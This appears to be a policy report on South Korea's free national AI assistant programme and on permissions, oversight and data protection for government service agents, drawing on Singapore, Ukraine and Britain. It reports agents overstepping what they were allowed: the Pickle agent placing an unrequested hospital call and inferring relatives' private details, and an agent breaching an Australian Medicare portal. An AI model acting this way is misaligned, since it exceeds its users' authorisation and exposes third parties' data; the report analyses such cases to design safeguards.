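If AI for All reaches 10 million users who each ask 20 questions a month and receive 500-token answers, its models will generate 100 billion tokens a month. Each of the 512 chips would average about 75 tokens a second, and perhaps three times as many in the busiest hours. Chips of this class can generate thousands of tokens a second when serving many people at once, so they could probably handle the chatbot alone. If each user also gives the agent two tasks a month, and each task takes 20 model calls of 500 tokens, the tasks would add 20,000 tokens per user to the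 10,000 for questions, tripling the total load.

When the government chose the companies in August, they were promising unlimited use without knowing how much it would pay towards their operating costs from 2027 or how it would calculate the amount. Lee Jong-geun had also told bidders that the supply of chips might change in 2027. The companies could reasonably expect the government not to abandon a flagship programme, but this uncertainty favours large companies that can absorb a bad year. A government could reduce it by publishing a payment formula before bids are due, with a rate for each answered question or completed task and a ceiling on the total.

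### Choosing the winners

Officials expected about ten bids and received six. The lead bidders were SK Telecom, Kakao, KT, ESTsoft, Genon and MKD, according to *풀스택부터 대규모 연합까지…'모두의 AI' 6개 진영 강점과 전략은* (남, 2026).

Naver Cloud, the cloud and AI arm of the country's best-known search company, did not bid. It said that after an internal review it had decided to concentrate on its current projects, which include work for shipbuilding and defence (이, 2026, *'모두의 AI' 공모 마감…네이버·코난 불참 속 통신 3사·AI 기업 총출동*). Konan Technology, another expected bidder, gave a similar reason. Both decisions make commercial sense, because shipyards pay for their AI, while a free chatbot costs money to run and its income is uncertain. They were still a loss for the programme, because it is partly meant to give Korean AI developers a mass market and one of the strongest chose not to take part.

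The assessment took ten days. In the written round, assessors examined the bidders' models and services and their plans for the chips and other infrastructure. In the second round, each bidder gave a presentation with a video of a prototype. The presentation was worth 100 points:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Accessibility of the service and plans to attract users | 50 |
| Quality, stability and security | 30 |
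| Contribution to the Korean AI industry | 20 |

With these weights, a large audience can make up for a mediocre product. For example, a company with tens of millions of customers could score 45 for reach, 15 for quality and 15 for its contribution to the industry, a total of 75. A smaller company with an excellent product could score 22, 28 and 18, a total of 68, and lose. The written round also covered the quality of models, so a very poor product might have failed there. But requiring a minimum score for quality and security would have been a more reliable safeguard than counting them as a share of the total.

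SK Telecom and KT are mobile network operators, and the third operator, LG Uplus, belongs to Kakao's consortium. The winning teams therefore include all three of the country's mobile networks and its main messaging app, as one would expect when half the points are for reach.

The ministry withheld the scores and the ranking because the bidders asked it to. Total scores reveal little about the technical plans that companies may reasonably want to protect. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell whether a winner did badly on security or a loser did best on quality. A government can avoid this by stating in the call for bids that it will publish every bidder's score on each criterion.

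### Three ways to reach the same public

The three services will open on the same day, each displaying its own name alongside the shared brand AI for All. The ministry's announcement of 2 December, as reported by 김 (2026) in *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시*, describes the launch functions broadly. The companies made more specific promises when they won the contract.

| | SK Telecom | Kakao | KT |
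|---|---|---|---|
| Name | A.dot All (에이닷올) | Toktok Baksa (톡톡박사) | Ieum Cube (이음큐브) |
| Main access | Phone calls and text messages, with an app and website | The messaging app KakaoTalk | An app and website, partner companies' services and television |
| Main models | Its own A.X K2 | Kakao's Kanana and LG's EXAONE | Its own model, with others from Upstage and Motif |
| Announced for 15 December | AI by phone and text | Questions, everyday tasks and applications in a chat with a character called Boksimi | Property and shopping information, with access by TV planned |
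| Promised earlier | 83 kinds of certificate, explanations of health records, medical bookings | Bookings and payments, a marketplace for other firms' agents | The same AI inside partner services, a memory of the user's interests and unfinished tasks |

SK Telecom has the best plan for people who find apps difficult. It also wants its AI to phone restaurants and offices that it cannot reach digitally, according to 서. That could help an older person who cannot book a clinic appointment online. A drawback of phone calls is that the caller cannot see the source of an answer or the form the agent has filled in. The certificates would come through a link with Government24, the state's online service portal, and the identity app PASS. The December announcement, in 김's account, does not mention the certificates, so some of the 83 may not be available on the first day.

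Kakao's service will require the least effort from users, because about 48 million people already have KakaoTalk and will not need to install anything. LG Uplus also plans a basic version of its phone assistant by the end of the year. The most ambitious part of the plan is the marketplace, where other Korean companies could develop, test and distribute specialised agents. This would let small firms take part in the programme. However, although the ministry selected the three operators after an assessment, citizens would also be using agents from companies it had never assessed.

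KT wants to place the same AI in services that people already visit, such as the portal Daum, the fashion shop Musinsa and the price-comparison site Danawa. The partners' services have more than 60 million users in total, according to 김's August article. That is more than the country's population, so the figure must count many people more than once. The design would let someone comparing flats get help without opening another app. It is less obvious how a person who taps an AI button in an online shop would learn that the same assistant can find them a housing benefit.

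With three designs, the ministry can learn which way of access works for which users, but only if the companies report comparable figures, such as how many users are over 70 and how many had never used AI before.

### A timetable with little room for testing

Lee Jong-geun conceded at the briefing that the schedule was tight, but said development would be shorter because the companies would start from finished models. That is true of the chatbot, since SK Telecom, for one, already ran an AI assistant for the public. The argument is less convincing for the agent, because much of the work is connecting it to government systems and finding out what happens when something fails.

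The ministry originally wanted trial services in late September and a national launch by late December. It let companies open the trial to everyone or expand it in stages. All three companies began with closed betas on 16 October (유, 2026, *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수*). The government scheduled its own first check of the services for the same day, to be held in private (김, 2026, *'모두의 AI' 16일 정부 첫 점검…SKT·KT·카카오가 꺼낸 승부수는*). The launch is now set for 15 December, which cuts the time for testing from about three months to 60 days.

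Each delay therefore shortened the period in which the companies could find errors with real users. This happens easily when a tender fixes the launch date and testing has to fit into the time left before it. An autumn trial also misses events at other times of the year. South Koreans file their income tax returns in May, for instance, so AI for All will already be a national service during its first tax season.

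The government can reasonably argue for moving fast, because models improve so quickly that a service prepared over two years may be out of date when it opens, and because public use reveals problems that invited testers miss. These reasons support launching the general chatbot early, but they are weaker for an agent that submits applications, because problems the trial missed could harm its first users. The ministry could have planned to open the chatbot in December and add each agent function once it had passed a stated test.

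### Counting users

Asked at the briefing how the ministry would measure performance, Lee Jong-geun said that users' experience matters more than benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models. He argued that people won't use a bad service, so the number of users may ultimately be the deciding measure. He added that the ministry should consider replacing a company after an annual review if its service had markedly few users. The programme reportedly aims for at least 10 million monthly active users, usually defined as people who use a service at least once in a month.

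The ministry took the same approach in August, when it eliminated the company Motif from its foundation model programme even though Motif's latest model had led on benchmarks. Vice-minister Ryu Je-myung explained that the model had done worse than its rivals on usability, which carried considerable weight, according to 정 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] 독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*. A high benchmark score does not guarantee that a model is pleasant to use in Korean, or that it responds quickly when millions of people use it at once. Motif has since joined AI for All as a member of KT's consortium.

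There is also a good social argument for putting reach first. 정 (2026), in *[국가재정전략회의]연내 무료 국산 AI 챗봇 나온다…'모두의 AI' 사업 착수* reported in July that science minister Bae Kyung-hoon wants everyone to learn AI as they learn the Korean alphabet and arithmetic, and to use it without worrying about the cost. The present gaps are large: 40 per cent of companies in the Seoul region use AI, compared with 18 per cent elsewhere, according to 김's August article. An excellent assistant that only enthusiasts used would not narrow them. Users are also easy to count, and low numbers give the ministry grounds to stop paying for a service that nobody wants.

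For many purposes, the number of users reflects quality, because people can tell whether a letter reads well or a restaurant booking went through, and they leave if the service keeps failing. But they often cannot tell whether advice about benefits is correct. If the assistant wrongly tells a father that he earns too much for childcare support, he doesn't apply and never learns of the mistake. He may come back the next week with another question, which makes him look like a satisfied user in the monthly figures.

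An operator with 6 million users that gets 8 per cent of benefits questions wrong would misinform 480,000 people a month if each user asked one such question in that time. An operator with 2 million users and a 2 per cent error rate would misinform 40,000. If the ministry judges by user numbers, it will keep the first operator and may replace the second.

The target is also a poor measure of whether the programme reaches new people. Kakao could meet it alone if about a fifth of KakaoTalk's users tried the assistant once a month, and a prominent button might be enough to get them to do so. All 10 million users could already be using ChatGPT. Since one person can use all three services, the ministry also has to decide whether to count people or accounts.

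A better measure would keep user numbers but set conditions on them. The ministry could count a service's users only after the service meets a minimum accuracy standard, count first-time users of AI separately, and report how many people return after a month. It could also publish the number of applications each agent completed correctly. Collecting these figures costs more than collecting a monthly total, but much less than running the service.

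The incentives the president wants, which according to 최 could include a "data dividend" for users, make such measures more urgent. If people are paid to use AI for All, the number of users may rise only because of the payments. To check this, the ministry would need figures from before the payments began, which it can still collect because the service has not opened yet.

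## Setting what an assistant may do for a citizen

Every bidder in the Korean tender had to offer an agent that checks eligibility and files applications, but the tender did not specify how much the agent may do on its own. A government has to decide this before it connects an agent to real records. The best basis for the decision is the harm an error can do, rather than the model, because the same model can run both an assistant that explains a fine and one that pays it.

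### Five powers, from explaining to paying

| Power | A typical error | Can anyone undo it? | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | Tells a claimant that she earns too much when she doesn't | Yes, if she finds out | Link to the official text, a person to ask |
| Read personal records | Shows a woman's new address to the ex-husband who has her phone | No | Identity check, narrow and expiring permission |
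| Prepare a form | Enters last year's rent | Yes, until submission | A source beside each entry, blanks where there is none |
| Submit it | Files for the wrong scheme | Only if the agency allows withdrawal | Confirmation, repeated identity check, official receipt |
| Pay | Pays the same fine twice | Often, but slowly | Spending limit, fixed payee, separate payment screen |

The order is approximate, because a wrong explanation that stops someone claiming a pension supplement can cost them far more than paying a fine twice. But they can check an explanation before acting on it, whereas a wrong submission or payment takes effect without any further decision from them.

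An assistant that only explains needs no login, and requiring one would discourage some people from asking about debt, divorce or a violent partner, because they do not want the state to record who is asking. Logging in would allow more precise answers, since the assistant could look up a person's income. But it would then be reading personal records and should meet the conditions for doing so.

A citizen's permission for an agent to read a record should name the record, the purpose and an end time, such as "your 2025 income, for this rent allowance, until midnight tomorrow". Reading doesn't change the record, but a disclosure can't be undone, and a narrow permission limits what a thief with a stolen phone can see. However, an agent confined to one record cannot detect that the same person qualifies for something else, which is much of what governments hope to gain from agents. People could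 opt in to a wider search, with permission that lapses on a set date unless they renew it.

An agent can do most of its useful work at low risk by preparing forms, because a draft has no legal effect. But people tend to trust a form that is already filled in, so the agent should show where each entry came from and leave blank any field it has no source for, even though the citizen then has more to type.

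Submitting a form can start a deadline, rule out another scheme or make the citizen answerable for a false statement. The citizen should see the final content and confirm it immediately before the assistant submits it, and should receive the agency's own receipt afterwards. Checking identity again at this point guards against someone else having picked up the phone since the login. These steps take time, and people who use SK Telecom's service by phone will need a summary by text message or a transfer to an official.

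For payments, the agency should fix the payee, and the citizen should approve the amount on a payment screen that the agent cannot operate. This is less convenient than paying with one sentence, but most people pay the state only a few times a year, so the minutes saved by letting the agent pay would hardly justify the risk.

An assistant that can do more than explain should also keep a log that the citizen can read, in plain words such as "14:02: read your 2025 income at the tax office". The log lets people spot actions they never asked for. It should be visible only after login, because on a shared phone it could reveal to a partner that someone has applied for housing alone.

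An immediate stop should halt the task, cancel any waiting requests and withdraw the permission. It cannot recall an application that has already reached the agency, so the agency needs its own way to withdraw one. Holding each submission for 30 minutes would give people time to notice a mistake. If someone applied just before a deadline, the agency would have to count the time of confirmation as the time of filing.

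People need to be able to reach an official who can finish the task. This takes staff time and reduces the savings from automation, but without it the service excludes anyone who cannot pass the identity check or whose circumstances do not fit the form. The official should be able to see the assistant's log, or the citizen will have to start again.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's government has published the most detailed official guidance on these choices among the countries covered here. Its digital ministry (MDDI) announced the framework in January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the framework, revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The guidance is for organisations that use agents, and its main requirements fall into four areas.

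1. Assess the risk and limit it in advance, by choosing suitable tasks and giving the agent only the tools and data it needs.
2. Keep people accountable, by assigning responsibilities and requiring human approval at important points.
3. Apply technical controls, test the agent before release, introduce it gradually and monitor it afterwards.
4. Tell users what the agent can do, which data it can reach and what they remain responsible for.

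IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists factors for judging how much damage an agent could do, including whether the agent can change data or only read it, and whether its changes are easy to reverse. In one case study, Dayos, a business software company, scored each type of internal IT request by the severity of an error, its reversibility and the feasibility of human review. Its agent handles 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

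IMDA also prefers limits that the agent cannot bypass. An agent told not to submit forms may still try, but it will not succeed if the agency connection accepts no submissions from it. Permissions should expire with the task or session, and an agent should never have more authority than the person it acts for. If the approval system fails, the default should be to refuse the action.

The framework is less helpful on who approves the agent's actions. It assumes that an organisation can train its overseers and check that they have the expertise to judge what the agent proposes. A ministry cannot train millions of citizens, many of whom use the agent because they do not understand the form. A public service therefore has to rely more on firm technical limits and on approval screens that people can understand without training.

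### Ukraine's Diia.AI

Ukraine has the longest public record with a national service agent. Its online platform for government services, Diia, has about 23 million users. Diia.AI opened on the platform's web portal on 1 September 2025 with a single service, the income certificate. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, called it the world's first state-run AI agent to provide services directly in a chat (Kyrychenko, 2025, *New Diia.AI tool brings artificial intelligence help to Ukraine's e-government portal*).

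Google supplies the model. The assistant originally ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash through Google's Vertex AI cloud platform, according to *Uniting with Global Tech Leaders for AI Development* (2025) by the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine. British and Swiss aid programmes supported its development. The ministry said in October 2025 that the assistant could explain more than 200 services, but in March 2026 it gave the figure as more than 150, with no reason for the difference.

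To get a certificate, a user logs in to the portal and types a request such as "I need an income certificate". Software between the user and the model, which the ministry calls a gateway, replaces personal data with codes before the text reaches Gemini. It then turns the codes in the reply back into readable information, as then acting minister Oleksandr Bornyakov explained in dev.ua's *People just sat there and attacked us*. The certificate arrives in the user's Diia account and by email, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026).

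The income certificate was a sensible first choice. The agent handles one kind of record, and the document goes only to the person it describes. If the certificate covers the wrong period, the user can order another. For a task like this, it is reasonable for the agent to act on a one-sentence request without asking for further confirmation.

The ministry added more services when it brought Diia.AI to the mobile app, in open beta, on 14 May 2026. Users could now order residence certificates for themselves and their children. The agent also notifies them of traffic fines and gives them a payment link, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). The ministry advertised this as paying fines in the chat, but by its own description the agent stops after providing the link, which is a good limit on its role.

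The portal added a voice mode in July, using technology from ElevenLabs. According to InternetUA's *Голосовий помічник у Дія.AI* (2026), the mode starts only after users confirm it in their profile settings, and the service keeps a written history of each conversation. Bornyakov has said that people will eventually be able to sell a car or register an address by voice. Both acts affect a person's legal position, so one spoken sentence should not be enough to complete them.

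The published usage figures are large but hard to interpret:

| Period | Figure from the ministry or its officials |
|---|---|
| First two weeks | 20,000 users and 64,000 messages |
| By March 2026 | More than 200,000 users and 6,000 certificates |
| By June 2026, portal | More than 350,000 users and 2 million messages |
| First month in the app | 3 million users |

*A global case study from Google* (2026), by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, reports that a quarter of all income certificates ordered on release day came through the chat. By March, there was only about one certificate for every 33 users. Many of the other users probably asked questions or were just curious, so this ratio does not show how often the chat failed. To measure failure, the ministry would have to publish how many people tried to order a certificate and did not get one.

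In May, dev.ua reported that the portal assistant had issued more than 350,000 documents in response to over 6 million requests. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the count of 6,000 certificates two months earlier, or with EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026), which gives 2 million messages by June. The June user count was also 350,000, so someone may have mistaken users for documents.

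None of these updates gives an error rate, but Fwdays' *Houston, We Have a Hallucination*, a conference talk about building the assistant, lists hallucinations and old government registers among the team's difficulties. Bornyakov said that a very large part of the requests were attempts to break the assistant, and that the team had to add another layer of protection. Ministry officials said in dev.ua's *Social engineering is more dangerous than DDoS* that testing AI assistants takes four times the resources of developing them. Any government budgeting for an agent should consider that ratio, although it comes from one team.

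The ministry that runs Diia.AI also runs the platform through which citizens already obtain their documents, an advantage that many projects lack. In *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2025), Dmytro Ovcharenko, a technical director at the ministry, nevertheless named connections to registers among the greatest challenges. He also said that 20 services account for 70 per cent of requests in Diia, and that the team would start with the ten most popular. By that measure, an agent permitted to do only a few tasks can be useful to most people.

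### Who may connect to Korean government systems

In South Korea, private companies run the agents but need access to records held by public bodies. SK Telecom's 83 planned certificates, for example, depend on access to Government24. According to an industry source quoted by 이구순 (2026) in *전국민 무료 ‘모두의 AI’ 내달 출시… 공공데이터 접근 권한 등 기준 정비해야*, the government still had no common rule in mid-November, a month before the launch, on which data and systems the three consortia could access.

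Public bodies say they cannot give private AI companies general access to administrative or personal data. Existing laws set different conditions for different kinds of data and uses, so their caution is reasonable. But without a common rule, each agency has to negotiate with each company. Twenty agencies and three consortia would need up to 60 agreements, and the same citizen could get a certificate through one service and be refused it through another.

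Song Kyung-hee, who chairs the privacy regulator, said in September that one-time consent is not enough for agents, and that organisations must keep checking that an agent uses its powers properly and be able to prove it. A workable rule would list, for each service, the data an agent may read, the steps it may take and the date its permission ends. It would also require a record that both the agency and the citizen can inspect.

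The government planned to decide on access after the closed betas and before the public launch, which would let it learn from the trials. But trials held before the rules exist reveal little about how well agents will work under them.

Park Yun-kyu, head of NIPA, which is helping to run the programme, admitted on 26 November that the original plan had given little weight to agent risks (이, 2026, *'모두의 AI'도 에이전트 부작용 대비…NIPA "안전조치 강화*). This is surprising, because the programme required every bidder to build an agent. Most of the agent functions, including benefit notices based on public data, will have to wait until 2027, and NIPA still needs additional funding for them.

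The delay is sensible, but another government could avoid needing one by publishing the list of permitted tasks with the tender and connecting one agency first.

### What Pickle showed about agents without clear limits

The Korean government's concern grew partly because of Pickle, a consumer agent from an American start-up with a Korean founder. Pickle opened in South Korea as a beta on 14 October 2026 and attracted 400,000 users in 40 days, according to 이데일리's *[단독] "식당 전화부터 KTX 예매까지 AI가 척척"…‘피클’ 40일 만에 40만명 돌풍* (2026). It phones restaurants, buys train tickets and writes shopping reviews for its users. It does this by going into other services' websites and apps, and *전화부터 쇼핑·예약까지 대신한다···AI 비서 앱 '피클' 주목* (유, 2026) lists Government24 among them.

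Users soon reported problems. In one case, Pickle phoned a hospital to make an appointment that the user had not asked for. In others, 이 reports, it used data in users' linked accounts to draw conclusions about their relatives. These reports do not show how common the problems are, but they illustrate two weaknesses in ordinary permissions.

The hospital call shows why permission to use a tool should not count as permission to use it at the agent's discretion. A user who lets an agent make phone calls has probably not agreed to every call it might make. IMDA counts sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need approval, and a phone call belongs in the same group, because by the time the user finds out, the person at the hospital has already heard the name and the reason for the appointment.

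The inferences are harder to prevent because the agent needs no further access to make them. Someone who links their email and calendar may reveal a sister's pregnancy or a father's debts without the relative's consent. Government records carry the same risk because household registers and benefit files nearly always describe several people. An agent should use facts about relatives only where the application requires them, and should not keep its inferences afterwards.

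The AI agent Pickle keeps records for a year of how it used cards and linked accounts, and not even its operators can delete them sooner, according to *AI 에이전트 '피클', 탈퇴해도 개인정보 1년간 보관⋯개보위 "법 위반 소지 있어* (서, 2026). Such records are hard to falsify and useful in a dispute. But they remain after a user closes the account, which an official at the privacy regulator said could violate Korean law.

Companies have begun to restrict such agents. The rail operator Korail blocked Pickle and other automated programs from its ticketing system (유, 2026, *소비자는 편한데, 기업은 난색···'AI 에이전트'에 빗장거는 이유*). The three mobile networks and the search company Naver have restricted calls from AI agents to their customer centres. They object that a human representative can show a letter of authority and an identity card, while an agent has no agreed way to prove what its user has authorised it to do (안, 2026, *"고객님, AI세요?"⋯통신사,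 AI에이전트 전화에 어떻게 대응하나*). They may still answer an agent's general questions, but if a request requires an identity check, they phone the customer directly.

That is a problem for AI for All, because all three networks belong to its consortia and SK Telecom wants its own agent to phone businesses. If a network cannot verify another company's agent, a clinic or a council office will have the same trouble verifying SK Telecom's. The state could issue a digital proof of delegation that names the citizen, the agent, the task and the end date, and that any recipient can check. Until that exists, the recipient can call the citizen back, which is slow but reliable.

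Some agents reach government systems without permission. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government learned of it only in September. Rules for approved agents do not protect an agency from unapproved ones, so the agency also has to secure its own systems.

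### The eight items in KISDI's draft guide

The Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a state research institute, is writing a guide on what companies should explain to people who use agents. It presented a draft on 12 November. The eight items, as listed by 안 (2026), in *"AI가 멋대로 결제해도 이용자 책임?⋯사업자가 1차 책임져야"*, are:

1. what the agent does and how far its authority extends;
2. whether it acts automatically, and when the user has to approve;
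3. which personal data and outside services it connects to;
4. what it has done and what has changed;
5. how to alter its permissions or stop the automation;
6. how it reaches decisions and recommendations;
7. its limits, and what the user should check;
8. how to object and obtain redress.

The list covers nearly everything a citizen needs to know about the safeguards described above. But a company could comply with all eight items and still give its agent too much power, as long as it explained this clearly. The second item would have helped Pickle's users only if the service had also been unable to place a call without approval. A proposed user-protection law would go further by requiring companies to build in such controls.

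The guide is also unlikely to be ready for AI for All's first users. Cho Sung-eun, the KISDI researcher who presented it, said outside experts were still reviewing the draft and it was not ready to publish this year. Without waiting for the guide, the ministry could ask the three operators to answer the eight questions on a single page before launch.

### A rent allowance, permission by permission

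These safeguards can interfere with one another. In an invented example, Mrs Seo, who is 71, asks an agent to apply for a rent allowance. The municipal register still lists her adult son at her address, although he moved out in the spring. Counting his salary puts her household income over the limit, so the agency will refuse her.

A cautious team might ask for her approval at every step. A different design asks for it only where her answer matters.

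| Step | Approval at every step | Approval where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Read records | Four permissions: address, household, income and lease | One screen with a switch for each record |
| Choose the scheme | One approval | The agent shows its choice and the reason |
| Fill in the form | Five approvals, one per section | One question about who lives with her |
| Attach the lease | One approval | It appears in the final summary |
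| Set the bank account | One approval | The account already on file; an official handles any change |
| Submit | A declaration of truth, then a confirmation | Both on one screen, with a repeated identity check |
| Total | 14 | 3 |

The household section is second on the form, so in the first design it is the seventh thing she has to approve. Nothing has gone wrong with the first six, and the screen shows her name and her son's, both spelled correctly, above the same "agree" button. She presses it, as many people would, and the remaining seven approvals don't catch the error.

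In the second design, the agent asks her directly, "The register says your son lives with you. Does he?" It preselects neither answer. When she answers no, the agent stops, because it has no power to change the register. It saves the draft and passes the case to an official, who can correct the entry and see what the agent has already done.

Suppose 2,000 of every 100,000 applications contain an error like this. If people read only one approval in five when there are 14 of them, about 1,600 errors go through. If four in five people answer the direct question carefully, 400 errors go through. The numbers are assumptions, but they show how adding approvals can make a service less safe.

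IMDA calls the underlying problems alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has usually worked. It suggests measuring how often people reject or change what an agent proposes and how long they take to decide, and both measures would work here. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a 90-word screen takes more than 20 seconds to read. If half of all users approve it within two seconds, they are not reading it, and the team should shorten or remove the screen. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, because people may be approving proposals without checking them or the agent may rarely make mistakes.

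Separate permissions do give people finer control, which is why the combined screen still has a switch for each record. Some laws may also require separate consent for certain data. An agency's lawyers might prefer 14 recorded clicks to three in case an applicant later complains, but the clicks wouldn't prove that Mrs Seo understood what she was agreeing to.

Once the agency has issued a receipt, the agent's permission to read her records should end. She may still want the agent to tell her when a decision arrives, but asking her permission every day would again mean too many prompts. A separate permission could let it check the status of this one application for 60 days, without opening her income or household records again.

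## Protecting personal data and testing the protection

Even if an agent has narrow permissions to fetch government records, people can still type personal data into it. Suppose a woman asks a British public chatbot, "My mum has dementia and I've moved in with her at 14 Mill Lane. Can I get Carer's Allowance?" The chatbot needs to know only that she looks after someone who is ill, but it now also has their address and the diagnosis of her mother, who has never used the service.

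### Where one message goes

Several organisations may handle this message before the woman gets her answer. For each one, a government should decide what the organisation may use the message for and on what legal basis, how long and in which country it may keep the message, and whether it may train a model on it.

Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* criticises how little the public can learn about the way government AI stores and processes data, whether governments build or buy the system. GOV.UK Chat is a partial exception. The table traces a user's message through the service, using DSIT's technical record and privacy notice, both from October 2025, when it was still in a limited test.

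| Point | Who holds the message | Hardest question there | GOV.UK Chat's answer in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | The user's phone and the app's provider | Purpose: what does the app link to the message? | A code from her government login groups her conversations |
| Operator | The Government Digital Service (GDS), part of DSIT | Legal basis | Her consent |
| Model supplier | Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's model in an account that GDS controls | Country and training | The EU; no training on messages |
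| Retrieval store | GDS, on Amazon's servers | Purpose: can other people's searches find the message? | No, the store holds only government pages |
| Agency | Nobody, because the chatbot only explains | Legal basis for passing data on | Does not arise |
| Log | GDS, with Google's software for analysis | Retention | 12 months |

GOV.UK Chat checks each question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds any, it rejects the question without saving it to the database and tells the user. The carer's question would probably get through, because a street address and an illness have no fixed pattern. The model would then process her mother's diagnosis, which would stay in the log for a year. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) says that the system filters out any personal information people provide. The privacy notice more accurately states that the system will process whatever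 the filters miss.

A chatbot that only gives information can reject messages containing personal data, since the user can ask again without, for example, their phone number. Ukraine's method of replacing personal data with codes before the text reaches the model works better for an agent, which needs details such as an address to fill in forms. Both methods depend equally on recognising the data.

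The table also simplifies the legal basis, which the notice sets out for two groups of people. GDS relies on consent for users, which is reasonable because the chatbot is optional and the same guidance is on the website. For people whose details appear on government web pages, GDS relies on its public task, but the notice cites Article 6(1)(f) of the UK's data protection law, which covers legitimate interests, instead of Article 6(1)(e), which covers the public task. The carer's mother belongs to neither group, and her daughter can't consent for her simply by pressing "send". People will mention relatives when they ask about benefits, so a privacy notice should explain what happens to that information and how a relative can have it removed.

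When a British citizen's question is processed in the EU, it leaves the country. The notice describes legal safeguards for this, but the location of the servers does not determine who can demand the data. Amazon and Google are American companies and must also obey American law. A government mainly worried about foreign access should therefore ask who runs the servers and who holds the encryption keys, as well as where the servers are.

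Teams normally work through such questions in a data protection impact assessment, where they describe the data flows, explain why each is necessary, rate the risks to people and list measures to address those risks. GDS completed one for GOV.UK Chat in September 2025. The technical record gives only the completion date, so its readers can't see which risks the team found or accepted. Publishing the assessment, with sensitive security details removed, would let outsiders point out any groups it missed, such as people in the carer's mother's position. The team should also revise it whenever the service gains a new function, because an assessment of a chatbot with no access to personal records covers few of the risks of an agent that files applications.

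### Who holds the data in AI for All

According to 안's record of the July briefing, South Korean ministry official Lee Jong-geun said that the service companies would store and manage what users type and be responsible for it. They may use it to improve their services if users consent, or after removing details that identify people. Lee added that the government would watch closely how they do this.

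This gives each company a clear duty and keeps the state from building one large store of its citizens' questions. But the companies need income from a free service, and conversations are valuable for training. When asked whether the companies could use the state's chips for training or improvements at quiet times, Lee said some such use should be possible. The state could then end up supplying the computing power for private companies to train on its citizens' conversations.

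Removing identities from a conversation is much harder than deleting a column of names from a spreadsheet. 정 (2026), in *공공부문 AI 보안, N2SF 2.0 제정 필요성*, describes an official who deletes resident numbers and an agency's name from a report before pasting it into a chatbot, although the model can infer them from the remaining clues. 정 argues this without measuring it, but examples are easy to find. If the only dentist on an island asks about debt relief, deleting the name does not hide who asked. The ministry could ask the companies to show that outsiders given a sample of "anonymous" conversations fail to identify the people in them.

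Another problem arises when the operator and the model's developer are different companies. The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) published a legal analysis of this on 4 December by Cho Soo-young, a law professor at Sookmyung Women's University, as 최 (2026) reported in *업무 위탁 개인 정보, AI가 학습했다면 위법 소지*. Cho distinguishes two uses of data that a company entrusts to an AI supplier:

- If the supplier summarises a conversation or drafts a reply because the company asked it to, it is doing the company's work, and the law can treat this as ordinary outsourcing.
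- If the supplier keeps the data and improves its own model with it, it is pursuing its own purpose. The law may then treat the company as having provided the data to a third party.

A company that provides personal data to a third party must either tell people who will receive it and why, and get their consent, or have another legal basis. Without either, training on the data may be unlawful, and the company that handed it over may share responsibility. Cho adds that a setting to switch off training does not help these people, because only the holder of the AI account can use it and they have no account. This is one professor's analysis, not a court ruling, but it follows from the law's ban on using entrusted data beyond the task.

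It matters for AI for All because of the quota for other firms' domestic models. Kakao, for example, plans to use LG's EXAONE alongside its own model. If Kakao runs EXAONE on its own machines, LG need not receive any messages. If Kakao calls a version that LG hosts, LG receives them, and Cho's distinction applies. The quota is meant to spread business among Korean developers, but it may also send citizens' messages to more of them. The operators could avoid most of this difficulty by hosting the models themselves, though this would take more computing and engineering work.

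From 9 March 2027, 12 weeks after AI for All opens, an amended privacy act will allow some use of personal data for developing AI. According to 박 (2026), in *AI 개발에 개인정보 활용 길 열려*, this includes data that has not been anonymised or replaced with codes. On 23 November, the regulator published a draft decree that would require a risk assessment before high-risk projects. It would also require developers to name a responsible person and destroy the data once they no longer need it, according to 박's report on the draft's safeguards.

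A company that qualified could perhaps train on identifiable conversations without meeting either of the conditions Lee gave in July. Such training could make Korean models better at Korean benefit questions, which would be a public gain. But people who use the service in December will do so under the earlier promise. The ministry could write the July conditions into its agreements with the companies, so that a later change in the law would not weaken them for this programme.

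On 26 November, 19 days before the launch, the agency NIPA was still discussing privacy protection with the three consortia, according to 최 and 윤 (2026) in *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건*.

### Why one consent is not enough

At a forum in Seoul on 29 September, the privacy regulator's chair, Song Kyung-hee, called for continuous checks on agents as well as a user's one-time consent. 이구순 takes this to mean that people should be able to check what they permitted and which information the agent used. 뉴스토마토's *제6회 '개인정보 보호의 날'…개보위 "신뢰 기반 AI 혁신 이끈다* (2026) reports that the regulator also plans to give companies and institutions more responsibility for protecting personal data.

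A single consent is a problem because nobody knows in advance everything an agent will do. In *김병필 교수 "AI비서에 '서비스 예약' 요청, 개인정보 전송 동의 아냐"*, 박 (2026) reports that Kim Byung-pil, a professor at the Korean university KAIST, argued in November that asking an assistant to "book it" is not consent to send personal data outside the service. Someone who asks for a clinic appointment probably expects the agent to give the clinic their name and preferred time, but may not expect it to mention their diabetes, which it learned about in a conversation last month.

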